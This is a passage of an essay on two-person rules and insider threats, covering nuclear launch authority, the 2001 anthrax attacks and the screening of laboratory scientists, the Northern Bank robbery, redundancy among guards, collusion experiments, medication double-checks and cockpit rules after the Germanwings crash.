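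William Perry, a former defense secretary, and Tom Collina want to take these missiles off high alert so that the president has longer to think. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems, built to run continuously, often fail to restart. He also fears that in a crisis both sides would race to get their missiles ready again, and that the side that finished first would be tempted to strike.

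None of this justifies letting one person start a nuclear war. In a first strike the president chooses the timing, so there is usually time to consult someone. The difficult case is when the president believes an enemy is about to launch. A consent rule would need to define when an attack has begun, and Knight-Boyle is right that officials could waste precious time arguing about it. That is a good reason to write the exception carefully, but not to extend it to every first strike.

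The case against sole authority is that presidents are as fallible as other people. Bill Clinton reportedly lost the card used to authenticate launch orders for months. After Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Nixon drank heavily before he resigned. A missile officer could have lost the job for that, but no official certifies that a president is fit for duty. The vice president and a majority of the cabinet can transfer a president's powers under the 25th Amendment to the Constitution, but they could hardly do so in the minutes after a launch order. In a 2023 poll, 61 percent of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority.

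Other nuclear powers seem to manage with more people involved in the decision to launch. War on the Rocks reports that almost all of them claim to have some form of two-person rule, and that many give an important role to a civilian defence chief or the head of the general staff. The details are often unclear, so it is hard to judge how much of a check these people provide.

### Proposals for a second consent

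Betts and Waxman would require two certificates before a first strike. The defense secretary, or someone the secretary designates, would certify that the order came from the president. The attorney general or a designee would certify that it was legal. The requirement would not apply under enemy attack, which removes most of the objection about delay. Certification would also protect against a forged order from a hacker or a rogue aide, and against officers refusing a proper order because they doubt it is genuine.

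Their proposal doesn't require anyone to agree that the strike is wise. The defense secretary's certificate further authenticates the order, and the attorney general's covers only whether it is legal. In practice, though, an official who thought the president had lost his mind could withhold a certificate, and the officers below would then have legal grounds to wait.

The larger weakness is that both officials owe their jobs to the president, who could dismiss either for refusing and look for a more willing replacement. The same problem arises when someone asks one approver after another until somebody agrees. Knight-Boyle doubts that a presidential appointee would be much of a check, and also objects to giving unelected officials what amounts to a veto. These objections are hard to press together, because an official too loyal to refuse would not use the veto.

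The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Top Scientists Release Plan for Changing US Nuclear-Use Protocol* (2018) describes a plan that would instead require consent from the vice president and the speaker of the House of Representatives. Both hold elected office and the president cannot dismiss them, so they would be a more independent check. The drawback is that officials would have to reach two more people before a strike.

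Members of Congress have proposed several versions of their own:

| Bill | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act | Approval by Congress before a first strike |
| Nuclear First-Strike Security Act | Certification to Congress by the defense secretary that a first-strike order is valid and legal |
| H.R. 8902 | Notice to Congress before a nuclear strike without a declaration of war |

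Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced the first of these in January 2025. The bill text (Office of Senator Ed Markey, 2025) treats a nuclear first strike as a major act of war that would violate the Constitution unless Congress had declared war. Requiring Congress's approval would be the most independent check, because the president appoints none of its members. It would also be the slowest, and Knight-Boyle points out that the bill deals poorly with a war already under way.

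Such a war is under way now. US forces began striking Iran on 28 February 2026 without authorisation from Congress. In June the Senate joined the House in calling for an end to the war, but Roll Call's *Senate joins House in calling for stop to US war on Iran* (2026) notes that the resolution was nonbinding. In December three senators were still trying to cut off funding for the war, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Duckworth, Kaine, Merkley Announce New Amendment to Cut Off Funding* (2026). Votes like these would come far too late to stop a nuclear strike. A law on first use would have to make clear to the officers who receive the order that they must not pass it on without the required consent.

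### The law in December 2026

None of these bills has become law. The president may still order first use without consulting anyone, subject to the law of armed conflict. The government's declared policy is to consider nuclear weapons only "in extreme circumstances", but Executive Functions explains that this is a statement of intent, not a binding restriction. US policy also forbids handing the decision to AI, but it does not require more than one human to make it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping echoed the commitment to human control in a 2024 agreement.

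Whether Congress could limit the president's power is unsettled. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief, and lawyers disagree about where one power ends and the other begins. Mulligan recalls in *Can Congress Limit President’s Power To Launch Nuclear Weapons?* that William Rehnquist, later chief justice, called this "the most difficult area of all" in the Constitution. Betts and Waxman prefer that the executive branch adopt their procedure itself, which would avoid much of that dispute, but a later president could cancel it. Dumbacher thinks limits on a first strike have better prospects than changes to retaliation, though few members of Congress have signed on to the bills.

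## The 2001 anthrax letters and the screening of laboratory scientists

In September and October 2001, someone posted at least five envelopes of powdered anthrax spores to two US senators and to news organisations in New York and Florida. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Two of the dead worked at a Washington post office, and another was a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut whose post had probably picked up spores in transit. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution, and one sorting centre in New Jersey stayed closed until March 2005.

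After seven years, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine researcher at the US Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had acted alone in sending the letters, although the notes inside read like the work of Islamist terrorists. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the case against him. The case never went to trial because Ivins took a fatal overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment.

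### A flask with one keeper

The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists have found in nature only once, in Texas in 1981. Investigators collected 1,070 samples from the 18 laboratories known to hold the strain and tested them for four mutations found in the spores from the letters. Eight samples had all four, and investigators used records to trace all eight to a batch called RMR-1029. Ivins had prepared this batch in 1997 and stored it in his laboratory's cold room. His colleagues agreed that nobody could legitimately use much of it without his permission.

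Ivins also kept the log of what went into and out of the flask. He made an arithmetic error of 100 millilitres in it, and investigators later found 14 withdrawals from before the attacks that he had not recorded. They put the total missing from his log at about 220 millilitres. One anthrax researcher estimated that each letter would have needed about 100 millilitres. Neither of Ivins's two technicians could describe the flask, so they could hardly have noticed a drop in its level. An inventory gives little protection against theft when the person best placed to steal is the only one who keeps it.

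Ivins could also work with the spores alone. From January to July 2001, he spent less than nine hours in the secure laboratory on evenings and weekends. He spent more than 31 such hours there in September and 16 in October, before dropping to about six in November. On each of the three evenings before the first letters could have been mailed, he was alone inside for more than two hours. The Department of Justice argues that anyone drying anthrax during the day would have alarmed colleagues, because treaties forbid it. Ivins could not explain the extra hours. The door records included every visit, but nobody seems to have asked about them until investigators reviewed the records.

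The scientific evidence is less conclusive than the FBI made it sound. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the evidence for 18 months and found that science alone could not settle where the spores came from. The Associated Press (2011) quotes the committee as calling the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". According to the National Research Council, the committee did not examine handwriting, Ivins's behaviour or other ordinary detective evidence. Its finding therefore does not settle whether he was guilty.

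There is also some doubt that investigators could rule out everyone else. PBS's *Secret reports with security spotty many had access to anthrax* describes two security reviews that found dozens of former employees still on the institute's personnel lists and new staff handling deadly germs before their background checks were complete. The FBI had already spent months investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, a former scientist at the institute who later received a settlement worth $4.6 million. But if the genetic match is right and Ivins was innocent, someone else used live anthrax from his batch without anyone noticing, which is about as worrying.

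### What the records contained

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of nine experts, the Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, to study Ivins's sealed psychiatric records. Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports its findings. Ivins had sought psychiatric treatment as early as 1978, for problems that the panel thought should have disqualified him from the security clearance he needed to join the institute in 1980. He was obsessed with a college sorority and had burgled its houses without getting caught. When the anthrax letters arrived, a psychiatrist who had not seen him for two decades immediately wondered whether he had sent them. Good Morning America's *Report 2001 anthrax attacks preventable* quotes the panel's conclusion that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "readily available in the medical record".

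Officials received some warnings and did not act on them. On his clearance forms, Ivins put question marks beside questions about depression and multiple personality disorder. Ronald Schouten, a psychiatrist on the panel, said that nobody followed this up, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Schouten also said that Ivins's therapists had sent letters that should have caused concern, and that officials never read them because of their "length and illegibility".

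Bunn and Sagan (2018), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage*, note that there were also warnings inside the laboratory. Subordinates reported Ivins's bizarre behaviour and said they were afraid of him, but nobody acted. He complained of his own dangerous paranoia, and nobody reported it. They think his long-standing eccentricity had "immunized" the institute against noticing anything worse. Most colleagues saw him as an awkward, harmless man who juggled at parties and played the keyboard at church. The FBI had suspicions about Ivins as early as 2004 but did not question any of his mental health providers until July 2008, the month he died.

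The panel had some awkward ties to the investigators. Its chairman, Gregory Saathoff, was a longtime FBI consultant, and the bureau supplied the case files and paid $38,000 in expenses. Saathoff said the members volunteered their time and that no agency reviewed or altered the report before they finished it. The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic* objects to treating a psychological profile as evidence of guilt. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) replies that the panel did not use a bioterrorist profile and that no member believes one exists.

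Hindsight is a bigger problem. When the panel members opened Ivins's file, they already knew what the FBI believed he had done, so their view of his guilt is weak as independent evidence. Their finding that he should never have had a clearance is stronger, because it depends mainly on what was in the records and what officials failed to read.

The panel made 14 recommendations, including closer scrutiny of medical records and a rule that anyone seeking a clearance must consent to their release (The Washington Times, 2011). These measures might well have stopped Ivins, but they could also discourage people from seeing a psychiatrist, as in the nuclear program.

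### Colleagues who were already worried

Ivins's case was not unusual in this respect. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) cites a study of employees who had sabotaged computer systems in critical infrastructure. Before the attack, 97 percent had behaved in ways that worried supervisors or co-workers, and their organisations had ignored the signs. In 92 percent of cases, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, a demotion or a dispute.

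The 97 percent figure comes from *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008). One abstract of the study gives 54 sabotage cases and another gives 30. The figure was probably based on 30 cases, because 29 out of 30 rounds to 97 percent and no whole number out of 54 does.

People often fail to report even blatant warning signs. Bunn and Sagan describe Sharif Mobley, who worked at five US nuclear power plants between 2002 and 2008 and was later arrested in Yemen over alleged involvement in al-Qaeda. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and told fellow union members to "look out" if a holy war came. The rules required them to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none did. Reporting a colleague can mean paperwork, an accusation of prejudice or an angry workmate, and people can easily hope that someone else will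 do it.

The researchers started with people who had already done harm and looked backwards, so the 97 percent figure doesn't show that watching for worrying behaviour would catch that share of saboteurs without casting suspicion on too many other employees. To judge how useful the signs are, an employer would also need to know how many harmless employees worry their colleagues, which is probably quite a few in most workplaces.

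### Five hundred innocent people

Suppose that 10,000 people work with dangerous pathogens and one of them is dangerous. A test catches 90 percent of dangerous people and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Five percent of 9,999 is about 500, so the chance that a flagged person is dangerous is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 500) ≈ 0.0018, or about 0.2 percent

A person the test flags is about 18 times as likely to be dangerous as a randomly chosen colleague. But more than 99.8 percent of the people it flags are harmless, and the dangerous person has a 1 in 10 chance of passing. For a flagged person to have even a 50 percent chance of being dangerous, the test could wrongly flag only about one harmless person in 11,000.

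No such test exists for this purpose, according to the National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009). It gives an example for the polygraph, or lie detector, with 10 spies among 10,000 government employees. An examiner can make the test more or less sensitive:

| Setting | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
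| Very sensitive | 1,598 | 8 | 2 |
| Less sensitive | about 40 | 2 | 8 |

The second setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly but misses most of the spies. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A second test would narrow the list only if it did not make the same mistakes about the same people.

Knowing what to test for is also hard. The National Research Council cites research finding that mental illness is no more common among imprisoned terrorists than among the general population, so a test designed to catch another Ivins might miss most terrorists. Motives also change. In a study of about 170 Americans who spied between 1947 and 2007, money was the sole motive for 74 percent of those who began in the 1980s, but for only 7 percent (one person) of those who began in 1990 or later. A credit check would therefore have been more useful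 against the earlier spies.

### Limits on working alone

A rule against working alone does not require anyone to know who is dangerous, and because it applies to all 10,000 people, no one is singled out. If the institute had required a second scientist in the secure laboratory at night, Ivins could not have spent those September evenings there alone, whatever he was doing. The rule would also help when an honest scientist spills something or faints.

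The second person would have to understand the work, because a technician who could not recognise the flask might not have recognised a forbidden use of it either. A scientist could also smuggle out a tiny sample of a germ and grow more of it elsewhere, which is impossible with a warhead. Even so, turning a sample into a fine, pure powder takes skill and equipment. When the FBI asked Ivins for his opinion of the powder in the letters, he said that these were not "garage" spores. Making such a powder is much harder for someone who cannot use the laboratory's equipment unobserved.

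Scientists disliked the two-person rule, and Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* records a "general lack of support" for it at a 2009 meeting. Experiments sometimes run past working hours, and a laboratory would need another trained person each time. Some easier measures would have helped at Fort Detrick, where the institute is based. A second person could have kept the flask's log, and a manager could have checked the door records once a month and asked Ivins why his hours had tripled.

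Screening is still worthwhile because a cheap check of criminal records and terrorist ties keeps out people who should not be hired, and may deter others from applying. Continued observation can catch changes that happen later. The National Research Council says that truly spontaneous attacks are rare and that most people show signs as they move from idea to action, though untrained colleagues are likely to miss them. Catching the signs in Ivins's case required only that someone read the letters and ask about the question marks.

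Because nearly everyone who causes concern is harmless, a manager should first respond to a warning in a way that does little damage to an innocent person, such as a conversation, an offer of help or a temporary ban on working alone. Dismissal can wait for better evidence. Employers also need to keep their other safeguards. The National Research Council relays a warning from industrial psychologists that a company might introduce honesty tests, drop its video surveillance and end up with more theft.

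### The argument over a national program

After 2001, Congress tightened the rules on select agents, the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Anyone with unescorted access to them must pass an FBI check, the Security Risk Assessment, at least every three years. The check excludes, among others, people with serious criminal convictions, unlawful drug users, people with suspected terrorist ties, and anyone whom a court or other authority has committed to a mental institution. Ivins would probably have passed for most of his career, because the police never caught him for the burglaries and he was not involuntarily committed until the last month of his life.

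His death led to calls for stricter screening. The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside advisers, how to make sure that scientists with access were reliable. The Army already had a Biological Personnel Reliability Program. Such programs are modeled on the nuclear one and can add psychological tests. NSABB's *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (May 2009) advised against requiring every laboratory to adopt such a program.

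The board found little evidence that the extra tests could identify dangerous insiders. It said that psychological tests can detect major disorders, but that detecting malicious intent is extremely difficult if not impossible. It feared that heavy screening would drive talented young scientists into other fields and move research to countries with weaker rules. It also thought that methods from the nuclear field suited biology poorly, because most of these germs occur in nature and much of the research happens in open university laboratories. It preferred a stronger FBI check, attentive managers and a culture in which reporting a colleague did not count as "snitching".

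By contrast, Culp argues in *Lessons not learned* that microbiologists should not be exempt from the scrutiny that nuclear weapons scientists accept, especially since an insider was behind the country's most notorious biosecurity breach.

The board was right to doubt the tests, but its claim that local institutions already screened their staff extremely well was less convincing. Its evidence was that fewer than 1 percent of applicants failed the FBI check. The National Research Council, which counted 192 rejections among 31,349 applications, points out that the same low rate could mean the check was too lenient. Nobody knows how many dangerous people applied. The board also had no briefing on the anthrax investigation's findings about personnel reliability, and the behavioural panel did not report until two years later. The board's advice to encourage reporting would not have been enough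 at Ivins's institute, where subordinates reported him and their superiors did nothing.

In January 2010 a federal working group proposed a compromise, with stricter controls for the most hazardous agents and lighter ones for the rest, as Tradeline's *Biosecurity Working Group Releases Select Agent Report* (2010) describes. The government adopted this approach in 2012. The top tier, Tier 1, includes anthrax, plague and Ebola. Laboratories that hold these agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and continue to assess it afterwards, and must have procedures for staff to report problems in themselves and their colleagues. Each institution designs its own assessment, so the rules do not create the uniform national program that the board opposed.

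Under the Tier 1 rules, only people specifically approved by the institution's responsible official, or by that official's delegate, may enter the laboratory outside normal hours. The federal rules do not require a second person to be there, so an approved scientist can still work alone with anthrax at night unless the laboratory's own rules forbid it.

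## When the second person fails: bank vaults, hospital wards and cockpits

The vault at the Northern Bank's cash centre in Belfast opened only when two keyholders worked together. On Sunday 19 December 2004, a gang went to both keyholders' homes. The next evening the two men brought £26.5 million out to the gang's van, then the biggest bank robbery in British history.

Kevin McMullan, an assistant manager, let in men dressed as police officers who said a relative had been in an accident. They put a gun to his head, took his wife away and threatened to kill her if he disobeyed. Other gang members held the family of Chris Ward, a more junior colleague, and drove him to McMullan's house to hear the plan. According to the prosecution's account in The Irish Times' *Northern Bank accused changed rota, trial hears*, the gang told the men to arrive at work separately and gave them phones for further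 instructions. The gang knew that McMullan had attended a lecture on kidnapping the week before, and told him to forget what he had learned.

RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery* reports that at about 6pm on Monday, Ward carried a bag of roughly £1 million out to a man in the street, which the police believed was a rehearsal. The van then came twice for the rest. McMullan had sent the other staff home, and the gang never entered the cash centre, according to The Irish Times' *Bank man tells of gang's death threats*. At one point a security guard came over to chat while McMullan stood beside two trolleys of notes worth millions. When the judge remarked that the robbers had not needed dynamite, McMullan replied, "You just need to take someone's wife away from them," according to The Independent's *Man cleared of £26.5m bank robbery* (2008).

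Prosecutors later charged Ward with taking part. He had drawn up the keyholders' rota and changed it late on the Friday to put himself on the Monday shift. The case collapsed in October 2008, when differences emerged in the evidence about the rota and the prosecution offered no further evidence. The judge found Ward not guilty and called the prosecution's decision to stop "fully justified and proper". Police blamed the Provisional IRA, which denied involvement.

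Better screening would not have helped against this kind of pressure. At a 2017 panel, recorded in Stanford Center for International Security and Cooperation's *Insider Threats*, the political scientist Scott Sagan described the bank's staff as loyal employees who were also loyal to their families. The gang pushed q in the earlier formula, p × q, close to 100 percent. The second key forced it to seize two households instead of one, which took more people and planning but was nowhere near a hundred times harder.

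The gang had to know which two households to seize. Ward's barrister said the rota hung on the inside of a door, where 35 or 40 staff, as well as cleaners, security guards and delivery workers, could see it (The Irish Times' *Northern Bank had security failures, trial told*). He also said a panic button was not connected. Choosing the keyholders at short notice would have made the robbery harder to plan. So would requiring consent from a third person at another site, if the gang could not find out who that person was.

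### How often insiders work together

Bunn and Sagan cite a database of crimes that RAND compiled in 1990, in which about 10 percent were conspiracies by several insiders. They contrast this with a survey in which most nuclear security experts rated a single insider as a highly credible threat, but none rated a group of insiders that way. In 1998, a group at one of Russia's largest nuclear weapons sites tried to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, possibly enough for a bomb.

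The 10 percent figure is a reason to plan for conspiracies, but it is not an estimate of q because it is a share of crimes, many of which probably needed only one person. A thief who can empty a storeroom alone has no reason to recruit anyone. If the storeroom needs two keys, the thief must recruit, force or trick a second person, so conspiracies should make up a larger share of the thefts that still succeed.

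In the same database, guards were responsible for 41 percent of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Bunn and Sagan do not give the share of staff who were guards, so this figure does not show that guards are less honest than other staff. Guards also have unusual opportunities to steal, because they may be on site when everyone else has gone home and they know how the alarms work.

### Why more guards can mean less security

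After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire. Engineers add redundancy, meaning spare parts that can take over when others fail, but an added part can also destroy existing ones.

Sagan's example is a jet engine. A second engine can keep an aircraft flying when the first stops, but it is also one more engine that could catch fire and bring the aircraft down. In an extract in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, he assumes that 40 percent of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If p is the chance that an engine fails, c is the share of failures that destroy everything and one working engine is enough to fly, the chance of losing an aircraft with n engines is

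1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ + ((1 − c)p)ⁿ

The first part, 1 − (1 − cp)ⁿ, is the chance that at least one engine fails catastrophically. The last term is the chance that every engine simply stops. With p set at an unrealistically high 10 percent to make the pattern easy to see, the chances of losing the aircraft are:

| Engines | No failures spread | 1 percent spread | 40 percent spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
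| 2 | 1 percent | 1.2 percent | 8.2 percent |
| 3 | 0.1 percent | 0.40 percent | 11.5 percent |
| 4 | 0.01 percent | 0.41 percent | 15.1 percent |

On Sagan's assumption, three engines are worse than one. Even if only 1 failure in 100 spreads, a fourth engine does slightly more harm than good. Sagan says Boeing used this kind of analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

Adding a guard can increase the danger if the guard is secretly working for the attackers. In 1984, after death threats against Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, officials brought extra guards to her residence. The officer in charge later admitted that they had prepared for an attack from outside. A long-serving guard whom she particularly liked and a newly added one arranged to be on duty together, and they shot her when they were alone with her. Officials could have made this harder by not letting guards influence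 whom they worked with. An added person who can only approve or refuse someone else's request is much less dangerous than an armed guard.

People also differ from engines because they know about each other. A guard who expects a colleague to check an alarm may not check it himself, which Sagan calls social shirking. Before Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009, two offices of an FBI-led counterterrorism task force knew he had been emailing a radical cleric. Bunn and Sagan report that neither office was monitoring his further messages, and that each thought the other was.

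Sagan modelled shirking with a lone guard who is 75 percent effective. Each added guard reduces every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on this assumption. He tried multiplying each guard's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for every added colleague instead. If an attack fails whenever at least one guard does the job, and their lapses are otherwise independent, the chance of stopping it is:

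| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 percent | 75 percent | 75 percent |
| 2 | 84 percent | 87 percent | 92 percent |
| 3 | 83 percent | 90 percent | 97 percent |
| 4 | 76 percent | 92 percent | 98 percent |
| 5 | 56 percent | 92 percent | 99 percent |
| 6 | 0 percent | 91 percent | 99 percent |

Bunn's versions are more plausible, since many sites employ far more than six guards and presumably benefit from the extra ones. But nobody had published data on how strong shirking is. A second guard helps in all three columns, and the disagreement is about the effect of adding more.

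Bunn suggested measuring the effect in mock attacks, which US nuclear sites already held using weapons like those in laser tag. Those tests need careful supervision. At the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee, managers at the guard company had told guards up to three weeks ahead which buildings the mock attackers would target. Several participants said the defenders had also disabled their own sensors so that the system would not record them as shot.

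Sagan's remaining concern is that people who feel protected take more risks. He argues that this contributed to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of its booster rockets, with a second ring behind the first as a backup. The night before the launch, managers at Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them of the backup ring. The cold stiffened both rings, and the shuttle exploded.

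Other accounts of the disaster emphasise pressure to launch on time, or a culture at NASA that had gradually begun to treat warning signs as normal. These explanations can all be true. A manager under pressure to approve something is likely to welcome a backup as a reason to say yes, and a second approver could provide the same excuse.

*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) argues that Sagan put too much weight on the pitfalls of redundancy. *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability* (Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema, 2004) agrees with Sagan that backup parts rarely fail independently, but says that a backup generally still makes failure less likely. Bunn adds that a larger guard force makes a two-person rule possible, and that one traitor among 20 guards matters much less than one among five. He also thinks guards who expect to win are more likely to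 stay and fight.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation of Sagan's argument. In the simulation, traitors made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made this worse. Overconfidence did not reduce security by itself, but it left the site more exposed to a traitor. The simulation is a useful test of whether Sagan's argument is consistent, but it is not evidence about real guards because it is based mostly on his own hypotheses.

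Sagan's warning therefore applies mainly to adding people without changing what they do. Bunn notes signs that some nuclear plants met new security demands after 2001 by making guards work longer hours, relaxing background checks and shortening training. An organisation that rushes to appoint more approvers could make similar mistakes.

### Partners who lie together

A second person may also see what is wrong and go along with it. Weisel and Shalvi (2015) studied this with a dice game in *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*. Two people each rolled a die in private. The first reported a number, and the second saw it before rolling and reporting their own. If the numbers matched, each player earned that many euros, so a double six paid €6 each. If they differed, both got nothing. Each pair played 20 rounds, and a computer chose one of them for payment.

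The pairs reported doubles in about 82 percent of rounds, when honest reporting should produce them in about 17 percent (one in six). *Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* (2021) reports that people who rolled and reported both numbers alone also cheated, but less. A later team repeated the experiment with pairs and got a similar result, though *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (2026) notes that the effect was smaller.

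The payoffs help to explain this. An honest pair can expect about 58 cents each per round, while a pair that always reports double six gets €6 each. The players did not need to discuss a plan. The first could report a six whatever the die showed, and the second could take that as an invitation to report a six too.

The researchers could not tell whether a single report was a lie, because any double might have been genuine. But a pattern of lying shows up clearly over many rounds, since an honest pair has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of reporting 16 or more doubles in 20 rounds. An employer could similarly check approval records for reviewers who accept one colleague's requests far more often than anyone else's. A high approval rate might only mean that the colleague does good work, so it would justify examining the requests but wouldn't prove collusion.

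*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined 34 papers on lying in groups, covering 10,923 people and 87,771 decisions. The experiments used 21 tasks. In some, one person made a report and another decided whether to accept it, much like an ordinary office approval. Groups lied more when they could earn more from it. When the same people played repeatedly, they lied more if their partners did, and lying increased over time.

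This is a reason to rotate reviewers. If two people always approve each other's work, a small favour may become a habit before anyone else notices. Leib and colleagues also cite research in which people who tended to follow rules limited the spread of lying in their groups. Writing in Scientific American, Leib suggests acting on small lies early and forgiving people who report wrongdoing they took part in. Forgiveness might have helped at Malmstrom, where missile officers who reported the exam cheating risked revealing their own part in it.

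The 82 percent figure is weak evidence about serious crimes, because nobody could punish the players and their lies cost only the experimenters money. Leib and colleagues found less lying when it hurt a third party, and less in field studies than in laboratories. A colleague who helps to pad an expense claim may well refuse to help steal a dangerous pathogen. The experiments are better evidence about small breaches, such as signing to confirm a check that nobody carried out.

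### Double-checking medicines for children

Hospitals use a second person mostly to catch honest mistakes. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a child, because the dose often depends on the child's weight and a miscalculation can be dangerous.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, measured how well double-checking worked at an Australian children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children, and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know how each dose had been checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

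The researchers called a check independent if the second nurse worked without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses, and the nurses carried them out as follows:

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check | 36 | 1.0 percent |
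| Primed check | 3,296 | 92.5 percent |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5 percent |

The required double-checks had no clear effect on errors. The odds of an error were 11 percent lower with a double-check, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 21 percent higher, so the study could not rule out a useful benefit. It also did not find that required checks made the errors less serious.

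This finding is about primed checks, because only 36 of the required checks were independent, far too few to measure whether independent checking works. A second person checked nearly every one of these doses, but almost none of these checks were done in a way that was likely to catch a colleague's mistake.

Suppose a doctor prescribes 150 milligrams of a medicine that contains 50 milligrams per millilitre. The right amount is 3 millilitres, but the first nurse misreads the label as 25 milligrams per millilitre and draws up 6. If that nurse holds out the syringe and asks, "Six millilitres, yes?", the second nurse can see 6 millilitres and truthfully agree. The mistake is in the calculation, which the second nurse never did. If the second nurse instead works out the dose from the prescription and the bottle, the answer will probably be 3 millilitres, and the two will have to find out why they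 disagree.

Suppose two nurses each get 5 percent of dose calculations wrong. If they work independently, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time, and they miss the error only if they also arrive at the same wrong amount. If the second nurse instead hears the first nurse's answer and accepts 90 percent of wrong ones, the check catches only a tenth of the errors, and 4.5 percent of doses are still wrong.

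Priming also makes agreement less informative. Two people who separately reach the same unusual number are probably right, because separate mistakes would usually give different numbers. If one has already heard the other's number, that alone may explain why they agree. In the dice game, the second player also saw the first player's number before reporting, which made cheating easy.

When the policy did not require a double-check, nurses still chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29 percent lower for those doses. This suggests that voluntary checks help but doesn't prove it, because careful nurses may ask for more checks and also make fewer mistakes. A colleague may also pay more attention when a nurse asks for a check because something looks odd than during the tenth compulsory check of a shift.

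Truly independent checks take longer because the second nurse must stop other work and repeat the calculation. The extra time is a good reason to require fewer of them. A hospital could reserve them for the most dangerous drugs and the hardest calculations, and drop some of the routine checks that seem to achieve little.

### Two people in the cockpit

On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit on the way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the door and set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain knocked, called out and tried to break the door down. About ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

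Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001. Crew outside could enter an emergency code if the pilots collapsed, but someone inside could override it, in case a hijacker forced a flight attendant to reveal the code. This let whoever was in the cockpit keep everyone else out, including the captain on this flight.

Three days after the crash, EASA, the European aviation safety regulator, recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. When one pilot left, a flight attendant would normally go in. US airlines already did this.

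A flight attendant in the cockpit would not meet the nuclear two-person rule, because few attendants would notice a pilot turning the altitude dial to the wrong number. But an attendant can open the door when the captain pounds on it, or call for help if the remaining pilot faints. Lubitz might not have tried to crash the plane with someone sitting behind him. On the flight to Barcelona that morning, he had briefly selected 100 feet several times while the captain was out, apparently as a rehearsal.

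Opening the cockpit door may not prevent a crash. A strong pilot could overpower the attendant, and there may be no time to act if the plane is close to the ground. In 1999 the captain of EgyptAir Flight 990 got back into the cockpit after the plane began to dive but could not save it. US investigators attributed the dive to the co-pilot's actions, though Egypt blamed a mechanical fault.

Opponents of the rule also said that it created new risks. The door might stay open longer while the pilot and attendant changed places, giving a hijacker a better chance to rush in. Airlines employ many more flight attendants than pilots, and the rule would give all of them a reason to be in the cockpit. An attendant who meant harm could then be alone with a pilot behind a locked door. Sagan raised the same objection to extra guards.

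Both dangers are too rare for crash statistics to settle the question. Pilots very rarely crash aircraft deliberately, but less than 18 months earlier, in similar circumstances, the captain of a Mozambican airliner had locked out the co-pilot and crashed the plane, killing all 33 people aboard. Flight attendants already work unsupervised around passengers and cabin equipment, which seems to weaken the argument about them somewhat, but one person has far more power to cause harm in a cockpit. Crew can address the concern about the door by blocking the aisle while it is open, as many US airlines do with a trolley.

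In 2016 EASA relaxed its advice and let each airline decide whether to keep the rule after assessing its own risks. An airline that dropped it was supposed to consider how well it screened and supported its pilots. Lufthansa, which owned Germanwings, and other German airlines dropped the rule in 2017, saying that it had not made flying safer and that the changeovers at the door carried their own risks.

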